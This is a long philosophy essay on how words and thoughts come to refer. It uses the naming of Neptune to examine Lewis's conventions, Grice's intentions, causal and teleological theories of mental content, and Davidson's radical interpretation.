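The astronomers of 1847 meet these conditions well. When the Bureau des Longitudes adopted "Neptune", it explained that the name had already prevailed among astronomers, which is the reason given in condition 3. Encke and Struve promised to give up "Neptune" if general opinion came to favour another name, so they cared more about uniformity than about that particular name (condition 4) and knew that another would have worked (condition 5). Publication in journals and almanacs made the result common knowledge. In October 1846 several names were still in competition, and there was no convention yet.

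Lewis held that a population uses an abstract language *L* if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in *L*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, speakers are truthful in *L* if they utter its sentences only when they believe what those sentences mean in *L*, and hearers are trusting if they come to believe it too. When an astronomer says "Neptune is rising", she believes that the planet is rising, and her colleague comes to believe it. They follow the convention because they expect each other to follow it and want to share information.

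Lewis may not have needed both truthfulness and trust. Schwarz argues in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions* that the trust condition is mostly redundant. If I take part in a convention of truthfulness, I already expect you to say "It's raining" only when you believe it is. So I will believe it too, unless I have reason to doubt your opinion of the weather.

### From sentences to words

This convention attaches meanings to whole sentences, because only a sentence can be something that a speaker believes. It doesn't determine what the words in the sentence refer to. In the small semantic theory above, "is a planet" stands for a function *f*. Let *s* be the function that swaps Neptune with its moon Triton and leaves everything else alone. Suppose that "Neptune" referred to Triton and "is a planet" stood for a function *g*, where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*s*(*x*)). Then the value of "Neptune is a planet" would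 be *g*(Triton), which equals *f*(Neptune). If we make the same change to every other predicate and name, no sentence changes its truth conditions, and astronomers are as truthful and trusting as before.

In 1975 Lewis admitted that he knew of no promising, objective way to say which of several grammars a population uses if they all give its sentences the same meanings. He later answered that some things are more eligible to be referents than others.

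The convention also doesn't explain how a name comes to have its bearer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two imaginary communities that use the same language in Lewis's sense. In one, a chain of use connects "Neptune" with the planet, as Kripke thought, and in the other a description in speakers' minds does so, as Frege thought. The notes present this as a possible problem for Lewis. I think it limits what he can claim for the theory but doesn't refute it. If his conventions explain which meanings sentences have in a community, a causal or descriptive theory can still explain how names contribute to those meanings.

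### Liars and unused sentences

Lewis's conditions allow for exceptions, such as lies, jokes and exaggerations. An occasional lie even depends on the convention, since a liar can deceive people only if they trust her. Lewis denied that a population would use the language if nearly everyone in it lied nearly all the time. He thought that ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle such an extraordinary case, and he allowed that each liar might individually use the language if he took himself to be an exception among truthful people. He said that people who use a lot of irony and metaphor are truthful in their language, but not literally truthful in it.

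Sentences that nobody utters are more troublesome. This is easiest to see if we apply Lewis's idea to one sentence at a time, as *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) does. A sentence then means that *p* in a group only if its members ordinarily believe that *p* when they utter it, and ordinarily come to believe that *p* when they hear it. If nobody ever utters a sentence, both conditions hold trivially whatever *p* is. English has infinitely many such sentences, most of them far too long for anyone to say. Conditions about what people would do if someone uttered such a sentence don't help, as John Hawthorne pointed out in 1990. If someone uttered a grammatical sentence with ten thousand clauses, we wouldn't come to believe what it means, but would suppose that the speaker was filibustering, had lost track of what he was saying, or was trying to set a record.

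Lewis replied in 1992 by giving up the claim that the convention covers the whole language. He now held that it covers only the part people use, and that grammar extends the meanings to the rest. Many grammars agree about the used part and diverge elsewhere, but most of them are what he called bent, meaning that they change their rules arbitrarily for sentences beyond a certain length. A straight grammar provides the right extension. This is plausible, but it makes the theory less purely social, since the meanings of most English sentences now depend on which grammars are straight as well as on what English speakers do. It also requires the grammar to assign meanings to words, so Lewis can no longer leave aside the step from sentences to words.

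### Speakers who never think about it

Most people have never compared English with other ways of talking and decided to conform, and Lewis didn't think they had to. A habitual action can still be rational if the person would override the habit as soon as it stopped serving her purposes. The common knowledge didn't have to be in anyone's thoughts either, as long as people could work it out by thinking hard enough.

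In a 1975 paper, Burge described speakers who don't meet even this requirement. Suppose an isolated community believes that its language is the only possible one, perhaps because the gods gave it to humanity. Its members don't know that they could have used other words, and might reject the idea if someone suggested it, so condition 6 fails for them. But their language is surely as conventional as ours, because the sounds they use are in fact arbitrary. The obvious repair is to keep condition 5 without requiring people to know that it holds. Lewis's account loses little by this change, since it can still explain why each person conforms.

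*Language Conventions Made Simple* proposes a more drastic repair. It treats linguistic conventions as patterns that people reproduce partly because of the weight of precedent. These patterns need no rational basis, and people need not conform to them regularly. This account fits the girl who copies "Neptune" from her teacher better than Lewis's six conditions do. But it also explains less, because we still have to specify which pattern she copies. If the pattern is the use of a certain sound for a certain planet, we need to know what makes it a use for that planet.

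Henry Jackman argues that deference raises a problem for Lewis's theory of meaning. Lewis explains the meanings of sentences by the beliefs that speakers express with them, so he needs those beliefs to have their contents independently of the community's language. Jackman calls this conceptual autonomy and argues that the work of Kripke, Putnam and Burge shows that people who share a language don't have it. The man in Burge's story believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and his belief is about arthritis partly because of what "arthritis" means in English, so we can't use the belief to explain what the word means. Lewis could insist that the belief is about something else, but Jackman objects that the man and his doctor would then no longer share a language, which is what Lewis set out to explain.

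The best reply may be that some speakers fix a word's reference and others defer to them. Astronomers who observe Neptune can have beliefs about it without deferring to anyone, and a convention among them could fix what "Neptune" means. The girl's beliefs about Neptune can then depend on that convention without circularity. It is less clear that this reply works for "arthritis", because doctors learned the boundary of the concept from textbooks and each other.

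### Talk without cooperation

In Lewis's account, speakers exchange information because they all want it. Keiser writes in *Non-Ideal Foundations of Language* that this picture puzzled her when she first read Lewis, because her own experience of language was partly cooperative and partly adversarial. People also use language to manipulate, insult and silence one another, and members of marginalised groups face such uses systematically. It is less natural for them to treat hostile speech as an exception that a theory can ignore.

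Keiser's *Coordinating with Language* keeps Lewis's idea that a convention makes a language the language of a community, but changes the type of action the convention covers. In Keiser's account, the convention is to use words to direct attention. Le Verrier lied when he told Galle that the Bureau had decided on "Neptune", but he still got Galle to attend to the idea that it had. He could do so because they both knew what French speakers use those words to bring to mind. His lie conforms to Keiser's convention as well as an honest report of the same decision would.

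A defender of Lewis can correctly answer that this lie, like others, worked only because Galle trusted Le Verrier. But that doesn't help with two hostile diplomats who understand every word the other says and believe none of it. Lewis has to call this an exception, or say that the diplomats rely on the conventions of more trusting people elsewhere. Keiser can explain it directly. Attention is also more useful for a theory of reference, because people can attend to objects as well as to possible facts. If astronomers have a convention of using "Neptune" to draw attention to the planet, that convention applies to the name itself and not only to whole sentences. But no convention about words can explain what makes someone's attention be on the planet, rather than on Triton or the two together.

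### Rules of use

Lewis and Keiser both begin with states of mind and explain language by the coordination of those states. Another tradition, which goes back to Wittgenstein's later work, begins with the rules for using expressions. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), takes these rules to be norms. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a sentence gets its meaning from the conditions in which a society counts it as correct or appropriate to use that sentence to perform speech acts.

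Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Someone who asserts "Neptune is a planet" commits herself to its consequences, such as that Neptune is not a star. Others may challenge her to show that she is entitled to the claim, and if she is, they may repeat it on her authority. A speaker who contradicts herself or can't answer a challenge has done something wrong, and the others keep track of it. The theory can easily explain lying as breaking a rule. People can break a rule without cancelling it, so the theory doesn't need most speakers to be truthful. García-Carpintero, who also favours a normative view, holds that speakers' intuitive judgments help determine which of the many possible sets of norms is in force among them. It is harder to explain what puts norms in force at all without appealing to what people already mean.

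Paul Horwich avoids that task by describing what speakers do instead of what they ought to do. He holds that an unambiguous word has one basic regularity in the sentences people accept, which explains all their other uses of the word. For "red", it is the disposition to accept "That is red" when having the sort of visual experience that a red surface normally causes. For "and", it is the disposition to accept "*p* and *q*" when one accepts both "*p*" and "*q*", and vice versa. Horwich applies his theory to individuals and Brandom starts with the community, but each could have done the reverse. The observer who mistakes a star for Neptune isn't a counterexample to Horwich's theory, because the basic regularity and her false belief about where the telescope is pointing together explain why she accepts "That's Neptune".

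Both theories work well for "and", whose meaning was hard to explain by its history, because that meaning seems to consist entirely in the pattern of inferences the word is used in. Names are harder, because the theories also have to explain how a name like "Neptune" refers to a planet.

If the rules covered only inferences from sentences to other sentences, they could not make one Oscar's "water" apply to H₂O and the other's to XYZ, because the two Oscars draw the same inferences with the word. Horwich and Brandom both include more than inferences. Horwich's regularity for "red" mentions red surfaces, and Brandom's norms cover reports of what people observe and the actions that follow from what they say. An astronomer's training likewise includes rules for finding Neptune with a telescope as well as rules for reasoning about it. According to Krause, Wittgenstein's procedures for handling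 expressions connect words to things by establishing what terms refer to in local "language-games". Lewis's conventions of truthfulness and trust then make it possible to join these games into a whole language.

Once the rules include telescopes and planets, however, they rely on the same causal contact that Kripke and Evans described. The rules may still explain why sightings count as evidence about Neptune while dreams do not. But the community's treatment of "water" can't explain why the rule for the word concerns the liquid itself and not its look and taste, because in 1750 every English speaker would have treated "This is water" as correct for a glass of XYZ. Brandom denies that a use is correct just because the community takes it to be. On his view, each scorekeeper distinguishes between what others accept and what is really so, and talk of reference expresses this distinction. When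 we say that Le Verrier believed *of Neptune* that it was 36 AU from the Sun, we attribute the belief to him and use our own word for what he was wrong about. This is a good account of what people do when they talk about reference, but it presupposes that our word already picks out the planet, and Brandom has to derive that from the norms for observing and inferring.

Horwich thinks it is a mistake to demand a further relation between the planet and the regularity that gives "Neptune" its meaning. For him, there is nothing more to the notion of reference than the trivial principle that "Neptune" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is Neptune. But this principle applies only to words that we use and understand. The two Oscars show that speakers whose dispositions are the same when described from the inside can refer to different things. To tell their words apart, Horwich must mention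 the surrounding liquid when he describes how the Oscars use them, and then their relation to that liquid helps to fix what they refer to.

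## Intentions and the contents of thought fix reference

Lewis explained the meanings of sentences by a convention about which beliefs speakers express with them. Paul Grice had earlier tried to explain meaning by what individual speakers intend. For Grice, words have their meanings because of what people mean when they use them, as Galle did when he wrote to Le Verrier that Le Verrier's planet existed.

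### What speakers mean

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) contrasted two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on a patient's skin mean measles, but if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice said that the spots have natural meaning and the rings have nonnatural meaning. Words also have nonnatural meaning, since "Neptune is a star" means something even though it is false.

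Grice tried to explain nonnatural meaning in two stages. He explained what words and sentences mean in terms of what speakers mean when they utter them, and what speakers mean in terms of their intentions. A sentence and its speaker may mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who answers a question about the weather in South Bend, Indiana, with "Well, South Bend is not exactly Hawaii". The sentence means only that the two places are distinct, but the speaker means that the weather in South Bend is much worse. As a first attempt, Grice equated the general meaning of an expression with what people intend to bring about by using it. He left this vague, and Lewis's conventions are one way to make it more precise.

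Intending someone to believe something isn't enough for meaning it. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder may intend the detective to suspect its owner, but he hasn't told the detective anything. It isn't enough for the intention to be open, either. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wanted her to believe that John was dead and to realise that he wanted this. But she only had to look at the head. Grice therefore added a third condition. A speaker means that *p* by an utterance if and only if she intends that:

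1. her audience will come to believe that *p*;
2. her audience will recognise that she intends this;
3. her audience will come to believe that *p* because they recognise it.

To show why the third condition matters, Grice imagined giving Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought Grice was trying to inform him of something and not just doodling. So Grice means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. Galle's letter is like the drawing. Le Verrier couldn't see the planet in it, and he had a reason to believe that Galle had found it only because he took Galle to be telling him so.

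Grice's definition excludes some clear cases of meaning something. If Galle already knew about the new star chart and d'Arrest was reminding him of it, d'Arrest didn't intend him to acquire a belief. When Peirce argued that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had predicted, he presumably wanted his audience to be convinced by his calculations and not by the fact that he wanted to convince them. A mathematician who mutters "So it must be further out" while working alone has no audience. Grice's followers have tried to amend the definition, but philosophers disagree about whether any version succeeds.

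These cases count against Grice's analysis of what speakers mean, but not against his claim that words get their meanings from speakers. Even a better analysis would not by itself explain what fixed the reference of "Neptune". When Le Verrier proposed the name, he intended his readers to form a belief about a particular planet. Grice's theory relies on such intentions but doesn't explain what makes them about that planet.

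### Words that inherit their content

García-Carpintero groups Grice with philosophers who base meaning on speakers' rational psychology, the states that they can deliberate about and control. Stephen Laurence has defended another approach, which starts with processes that speakers are not aware of. Many cognitive scientists believe that people think in an inner system of symbols, or "language of thought". On Laurence's approach, understanding a sentence involves pairing its words with such symbols, and each word means for a person whatever the symbol she pairs with it means.

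This view can account for the solitary mathematician because it doesn't require an audience. It also applies directly to single words, whereas Grice and Lewis begin with whole utterances. There are also good reasons to think that some thoughts have content before language does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that infants seem to represent things before they can speak, and that thinking animals seem to have evolved before systems of communication. The sign "%" means percent because people arranged that it should, but they could think about percentages without any such arrangement.

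Grice and Laurence explain the meanings of words by the contents of minds, so they still need a theory of why a brain state is about cows or Neptune. Philosophers often write inner symbols in capitals, so COW is the symbol a person uses to think about cows.

### Muddy horses

The simplest answer is that COW means cow because cows cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a crude causal theory, on which a state represents that a cow is present if and only if the presence of a cow always causes it. Now suppose that a farmer mistakes a muddy horse at dusk for a cow, so the horse causes COW. The theory implies that COW doesn't mean cow, because something other than a cow has caused it. At best it means "cow or muddy horse", in which case the farmer has made no mistake. The same would happen with any other error. Jerry Fodor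 named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

Replacing causes with information, meaning a reliable correlation between an inner state and something in the world, doesn't help. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip what she sees. At first she reaches for things on the wrong side, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. But her visual states carry just as much information about their positions as before, so information alone can't explain the error.

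Causal theories also have to explain why COW is about cows rather than the light they reflect or the images they form on the retina, which also cause COW. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content ("distal" means distant). For Neptune, the chain of causes includes light that travels for about four hours, a telescope and an eye.

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that only causes that operate in normal conditions determine content. A tree with twelve rings was twelve years old if the weather was normal, since a very bad year might leave no ring. Likewise, COW might mean whatever causes it in good light and at a reasonable distance. Fodor objected that even if COW means "cow" in good light, it could mean "cow or muddy horse" at dusk. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't solve the problem of distal content either, because retinal images also cause COW in good light.

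Fred Dretske looked for the right causes in a period of learning. For Dretske, one event indicates another only if, given certain background conditions, the probability of the second given the first is 1. Indication therefore can't be mistaken. But a teacher can train a child until COW indicates cows. COW then has the function of indicating cows, so if a muddy horse later causes it, the child has made an error. Fodor replied that there is no clear moment when learning stops, and that a muddy horse would have caused COW during the training too, if the child had met one, so we could say that she learned to detect cows or muddy horses. The teacher intended her to learn about cows, but Dretske can't appeal to this, because the teacher's intention already has content.

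### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the fact that the farmer's mistake depends on his getting things right at other times. Muddy horses cause COW only because cows do. If cows no longer caused it, then horses that look like cows wouldn't cause it either. But if the farmer became better at recognising muddy horses, cows would still cause COW. In Fodor's theory, COW means cow if:

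1. it is a law that cows cause COW;
2. if anything else causes COW, its doing so depends on cows causing COW, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a given time and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivating isn't a thought about food. The theory can also allow for causes of COW that don't look like cows. The question "What animal goes 'moo'?" may cause COW, but only because COW is connected to cows.

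An electrode in the right place could cause COW by stimulating the neurons directly, and it would do so even if cows had no effect on them. Since nearly every brain state has possible causes of this kind, the second condition may never hold. Pairs of things that people can't tell apart are also a problem. Jewellers once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could distinguish. If either mineral had stopped causing JADE, the other would have stopped too. Fodor requires the dependence to be one-sided, so on his theory the symbol can't mean either mineral. It also can't mean jade in general, because its link with jade would break if its link with either mineral did.

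A more basic objection is that the dependence itself needs explaining. Muddy horses cause COW only because cows do, and the obvious reason is that COW means cow and the farmer mistakes muddy horses for cows. Fodor can reply that his theory requires only that the dependence exists. But if it exists because of what COW means, it can't also give COW its meaning.

Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) uses frequencies instead of dependence. It applies only to symbols for natural kinds. On this theory, such a symbol means the kind whose members are most likely to cause it. Suppose a child has met six horses, three cows and four donkeys, and the symbol COW came to mind when she saw four of the horses, all three cows and one donkey. The success rates are 4/6, 3/3 and 1/4, so COW means cow, although horses caused it more often. The theory handles most cases involving muddy horses or electrodes,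 because it counts only what has happened to the person. But a young child may think of pigs every time someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" and only sometimes when she sees a pig. If questions count as a kind, her symbol for pigs would mean the question.

### What a frog represents

Teleosemantics is the view that a state's content depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. Functions are useful here because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't do so. As Artiga explains in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, most of these theories define a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection recently favoured traits of that type. For example, the function of salivary glands is to secrete saliva because that is how they benefited the animals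 that had them. If COW has a function connected with cows, a muddy horse can cause it without becoming part of its content.

The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. Some state in its brain connects the sight with the tongue's movement. Bergman lists three plausible contents for this state: that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving. A BB pellet would also cause the state, but it seems wrong to say that the state represents pellets.

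Fodor argued that natural selection doesn't favour one description of what the frog snaps at over another. If everything small, dark and moving around the frog's ancestors was a fly, then an ancestor that snapped at flies did exactly as well as one that snapped at small, dark, moving things. Even if some of those things weren't flies, the mechanism behind the snapping spread because it responded to a certain appearance, which helped the frog catch things, which fed it, which helped it reproduce. Each of these effects could arguably be the mechanism's function.

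Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the part of the animal that uses the state. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning has adapted them to each other. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. The state's content is what had to be true when the consumer did its job in the way that made frogs with such a mechanism successful. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the state means that there is food there, not that there is a certain image on the retina.

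Karen Neander looks instead at the producer, and asks what natural selection favoured the visual system for responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't detect nutritional value, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. So the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. Neander also has an answer to the problem of distal content: the visual system responds to light in order to respond to the object, and not the reverse, so the state represents the object rather than the light.

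Both theories allow for mistakes, but not the same ones:

| | Content of the frog's state | A passing pellet causes it | Brain damage makes a large object cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | There is frog food here | Error | Error, unless the object is food |
| Neander | There is something small, dark and moving here | No error | Error |

Critics of Millikan say the contents her theory assigns are too specific. An infected fly doesn't help the frog, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is standing nearby, so it seems the frog's visual state should mean "food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system couldn't have the function of producing states that correspond to such a complicated condition, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on the system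 that produces the state.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a harder case for Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to look at the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the state represents that there are no snorf in that direction. But a kimu may never have met a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. In Neander's theory the state represents red, which seems right.

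Millikan replies that animals often need to represent things they can't see. A tortoise can't see that a plant is nourishing, but it needs some way to represent food. Her theory better explains why the frog's snapping tends to succeed, while Neander's better explains how the frog's vision works. If these are different questions, the frog's state may have no single correct content. Bergman accepts this, arguing that the indeterminacy is mild, like vagueness, and needn't spread to human beliefs.

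David Papineau's version of teleosemantics is designed for creatures with beliefs and desires. It starts with desires, whose content is the effect that led natural selection or learning to favour them, such as getting food. A belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it would satisfy the desires that motivate them. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, that belief is true if there is food in the fridge. But she also relies on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether she can open it, so Papineau begins with the conditions under which whole sets of beliefs lead to success, and works out what one belief contributes by comparing different sets that contain it. Success also depends on things about which she may have no beliefs, such as the amount of oxygen in the room, and it is unclear how the theory should exclude these from the contents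 of her beliefs.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles coming together by accident in a swamp and forming an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to discuss philosophy with them. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on functions and functions depend on history, he has no beliefs or desires and sees nothing as red or round, which many people find hard to believe.

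Millikan and Neander think the intuition that Swampman could have thoughts is mistaken. If water is H₂O, there could never have been water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. Likewise, it might seem possible for Swampman to have thoughts even if having thoughts requires a certain history. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics concerns what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary being can't refute it. Critics doubt that he can say this and still claim to have explained what content is. Bence Nanay suggests defining functions without mentioning the past, so that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's thoughts would then have content from the start, but this definition has met heavy criticism.

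The intuition about Swampman is strongest for experience. If he is in the same physical state as someone looking at a tomato, it is hard to deny that something seems red to him. The intuition is much weaker for names. When Swampman first says "Neptune is cold", he has never seen the planet, read about it or met anyone who has. Kripke's theory implies that he isn't referring to Neptune, because no chain of use connects him to it. This seems right, or at least not absurd. So Swampman is a serious objection to the view that all content depends on history, but a much weaker one to the view that reference to particular things does.

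### Functions from feedback

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) keeps the connection with history but allows it to be short. Shea looks for systems with three features:

1. They produce some outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
2. Something has stabilised this outcome. It may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival.
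3. The system produces the outcome by means of internal states that stand in useful relations to the world.

A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the first condition, but one that also responds to light does. The useful relations may be correlations or structural correspondences, like that between distances on a map and distances between towns. What a state represents depends on which of these relations explain how the system achieves the outcome.

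As Landau and Keren (2026) describe in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but holds that he begins to acquire them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. Suppose he reaches for a cup, misses and corrects his aim until he can pick it up. The states that guide his hand now have a history of success, which their correlation with the cup's position helps to explain. This view is more plausible than one that requires a history of natural selection. It also fits human beings, since natural selection can't have shaped each of our concepts separately.

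Shea's conditions are not very demanding, however, and seem to imply that many plants and bacteria have representations. Tyler Burge has argued, against teleosemantics in general, that talk of representation explains nothing in such cases. Shea's account may also assign overly specific contents, as Millikan's does, because both rely on the conditions that explain success.

### Thinking about Neptune

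Neptune made no difference to which of our ancestors survived. Nobody has touched it either, but that is not in itself a problem for causal theories, since its light reaches our telescopes and its gravity affects Uranus. Dretske's later work suggests why astronomers' thoughts are about the planet and not about dots of light. He discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down to mud without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that their magnets wrongly indicated the way to safety, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. Astronomers can do this. They have detected Neptune through Uranus's motion, through telescopes and with a spacecraft, so there is no fixed list of nearer causes that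 their thoughts could be about instead.

But most thoughts about Neptune occur when nobody is observing it, and they are not signs that it is present. Fodor's theory handles this somewhat better because it allows anything to cause NEPTUNE as long as the connection depends on Neptune's causing it. When an observer sees a faint star and thinks it is Neptune, her mistake plausibly depends on the fact that Neptune can cause the same thought. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks in discussing Vulcan, laws connect properties, not individuals. There might be a law that planets cause PLANET, but there is no law about Neptune.

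Fodor could treat NEPTUNE as a complex symbol built from simpler symbols for planets, disturbing and Uranus. This works well for VULCAN, since there was no planet to cause that symbol. For NEPTUNE, however, it brings back descriptivism, applied to thoughts instead of words, and it still has to explain how the symbol for Uranus refers to an individual.

The difficulty for teleosemantics is that natural selection didn't favour any state for its connection with Neptune. Millikan answers with what she calls derived functions. An octopus has mechanisms for producing camouflage. When it settles on a background that no octopus has met before, the pattern on its skin has the function of matching that background, because that is what the mechanisms are for. People may likewise have inherited mechanisms for recognising individuals, for example by their faces. When such a mechanism produces a concept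 of someone new, the concept has the function of keeping track of that person. If we have a more general ability of this kind, Galle's concept could have had the function of keeping track of Neptune. It is less clear how this applies to Le Verrier, who had inferred that there was a planet but had not yet recognised anything.

Neander offers her theory only for the contents of perception. It might explain how Galle's visual system represented a point of light, but we would need another theory to explain his thought that this was Le Verrier's planet. Papineau can say that concepts get their contents from simple beliefs and desires and then combine into new ones. That would explain a thought about an eighth planet if we already have the concepts of a planet and the number eight, but it too leads back towards the view that descriptions fix reference.

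Shea's account suggests a better explanation, although he developed it for much simpler representations. Galle pointed the telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found a planet. Later astronomers compared their predictions with what they saw and corrected the calculated orbit. Neptune's position explains why the search succeeded and why the corrections improved later predictions. If this sort of feedback creates functions, it explains why Le Verrier's mistakes about the orbit and mass didn't prevent him and his successors from thinking about the planet.

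But feedback doesn't solve the qua problem, because every successful prediction of where Neptune would appear also correctly predicted where its visible surface would appear. This example illustrates Frances Egan's claim, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that no existing informational or teleological theory singles out contents as fine-grained and determinate as we take the contents of our thoughts to be.

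The girl in the classroom has never used a prediction about Neptune to find anything. She borrowed the name from other people, so in her case the word had its reference first and her thought inherited it. Grice and Laurence propose the opposite order, which is more plausible for Le Verrier and Galle, who were thinking about the planet before it had a name.

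## The best overall interpretation fixes reference

Interpretationism is the view that a speaker's words and thoughts have whatever contents the best overall interpretation of her gives them. One interpretation covers both, so neither has to get its content from the other. Certain facts about the speaker make one interpretation better than its rivals, and those facts fix what she means whether or not anyone carries the interpretation out. Donald Davidson developed the most influential version, starting from the question of what form a theory of meaning for a language should take.

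### Davidson's truth theories

People who have learned a finite vocabulary can understand endlessly many sentences. In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) asked what a theory must contain to show how they can. He argued that merely assigning each word an entity as its meaning doesn't help. Two rules determine what "the father of Annette" refers to. "Annette" refers to Annette, and putting "the father of" in front of a term makes a new term that refers to the father of whoever the original term refers to. The same rules cover "the father of the father of Annette" and every longer such phrase, yet neither rule assigns an entity to "the father of".

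Davidson treated whole sentences in the same spirit. For every sentence of the language, he wanted the theory to imply a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*

where *s* names the sentence and *p* is that same sentence or a translation of it. A theory with finitely many axioms can imply infinitely many such statements. The three clauses for "Neptune is a planet" come close to being a small theory of this type, but Davidson didn't take predicates to refer to functions. His axiom would be that a name followed by "is a planet" makes a true sentence if and only if the name refers to a planet.

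Reference makes such a theory shorter, as Williams (2012) shows in *Davidson on reference*. Ten names and ten predicates form a hundred simple sentences. A theory with a separate axiom for each sentence, plus one each for "not" and "and", would need 102 axioms. A theory with an axiom for each name and predicate instead needs only 22, and a person who learns one more name can immediately understand ten more sentences. An account of the parts is even harder to avoid for sentences like "Something is blue", which may be true because of a thing that has no name.

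"If and only if" requires only that both sides have the same truth value, so it is correct, if odd, to say that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that a theory with this consequence would also have to get every other sentence right. If the theory reached this result by making "snow" apply to grass, it would be wrong about "That's snow" when someone said it while pointing at a snowdrift. This reply doesn't exclude every oddity, because, as Williams points out, even a sensible theory implies that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs and everything is identical to itself. We can exclude such statements by counting only those we derive by following the sentence's grammar step by step.

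A truth theory also helps only someone who already understands the language it is stated in. Ludwig (2018), in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, concludes that to avoid this circularity we must relate words to their roles in communication and describe those roles in more basic terms. Davidson's account of how to test a truth theory partly does this.

### Interpreting a stranger

Suppose an interpreter visits an observatory where the astronomers speak a language that nobody has translated. She notices that they hold the sentence "Neru tal" true when Neptune is above the horizon, and at no other time. She infers that "Neru tal" is true if and only if Neptune is above the horizon. Davidson called this "radical interpretation", adapting W. V. Quine's term "radical translation".

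The interpreter has assumed that the astronomers are right about what they see. If they take Neptune for a comet, "Neru tal" might mean that the comet has risen, and they would hold it true on exactly the same nights. Which sentences people hold true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the people believe, and she doesn't yet know either. Davidson's solution, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas quote in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, was to find "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied".

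The interpreter follows the principle of charity, looking for a truth theory that matches the sentences the astronomers hold true, as far as possible, with sentences she holds true herself. Some mismatches will remain, and in those cases either the astronomers or the interpreter must be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into a requirement of coherence, that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and one of correspondence, that they mostly fit the world. The interpreter needs charity because, if she allowed the astronomers to be wrong about anything at any time, nothing they did would count in favour of one interpretation over another.

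Davidson's evidence includes an attitude, holding a sentence true, so it isn't purely behavioural. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* quotes his remark that he despaired of behaviourism. But an interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what it means, so the account doesn't presuppose the meanings it is supposed to explain.

This approach has several strengths. Children learn their first language from what they can observe of other people and their shared surroundings, so it would be strange if meanings depended on something nobody could detect. The approach also applies to every kind of word. A causal theorist has to find a relation that connects "Neptune" with a planet, and then others for "seven", "and" and "mostly". Davidson doubted that a language could be built up in this way, and he didn't need to build one up, since he asked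 only whether a theory of the whole language fits what its speakers do. Charity also explains some ordinary judgments about reference. A reader of Ovid who says that Neptune carries a trident and is Jupiter's brother would be wildly wrong if she meant the planet, so we take her to be talking about the god.

### Could a speaker be wrong about nearly everything?

If the best interpretation is the one that makes most of a speaker's beliefs true, nobody can be mostly wrong. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because it seems possible that a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding it false experiences, would have a completely mistaken picture of the world.

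Davidson accepted the consequence and argued that it is less surprising than it sounds. Le Verrier could be wrong about Neptune's distance only because he was right about many other things, such as that planets orbit the Sun and that Uranus was not in its predicted position. Ancient astronomers who thought the stars were fixed to a sphere still knew which ones rose in winter. Without enough true beliefs of this sort, it is unclear what the false ones are about. However, the interpreter can only maximise the speaker's agreement with herself, and she may share the speaker's mistakes. Davidson later answered that an interpreter who knew everything would also have to find the speaker mostly right. This is convincing only if we already agree that such an interpreter would have to use charity.

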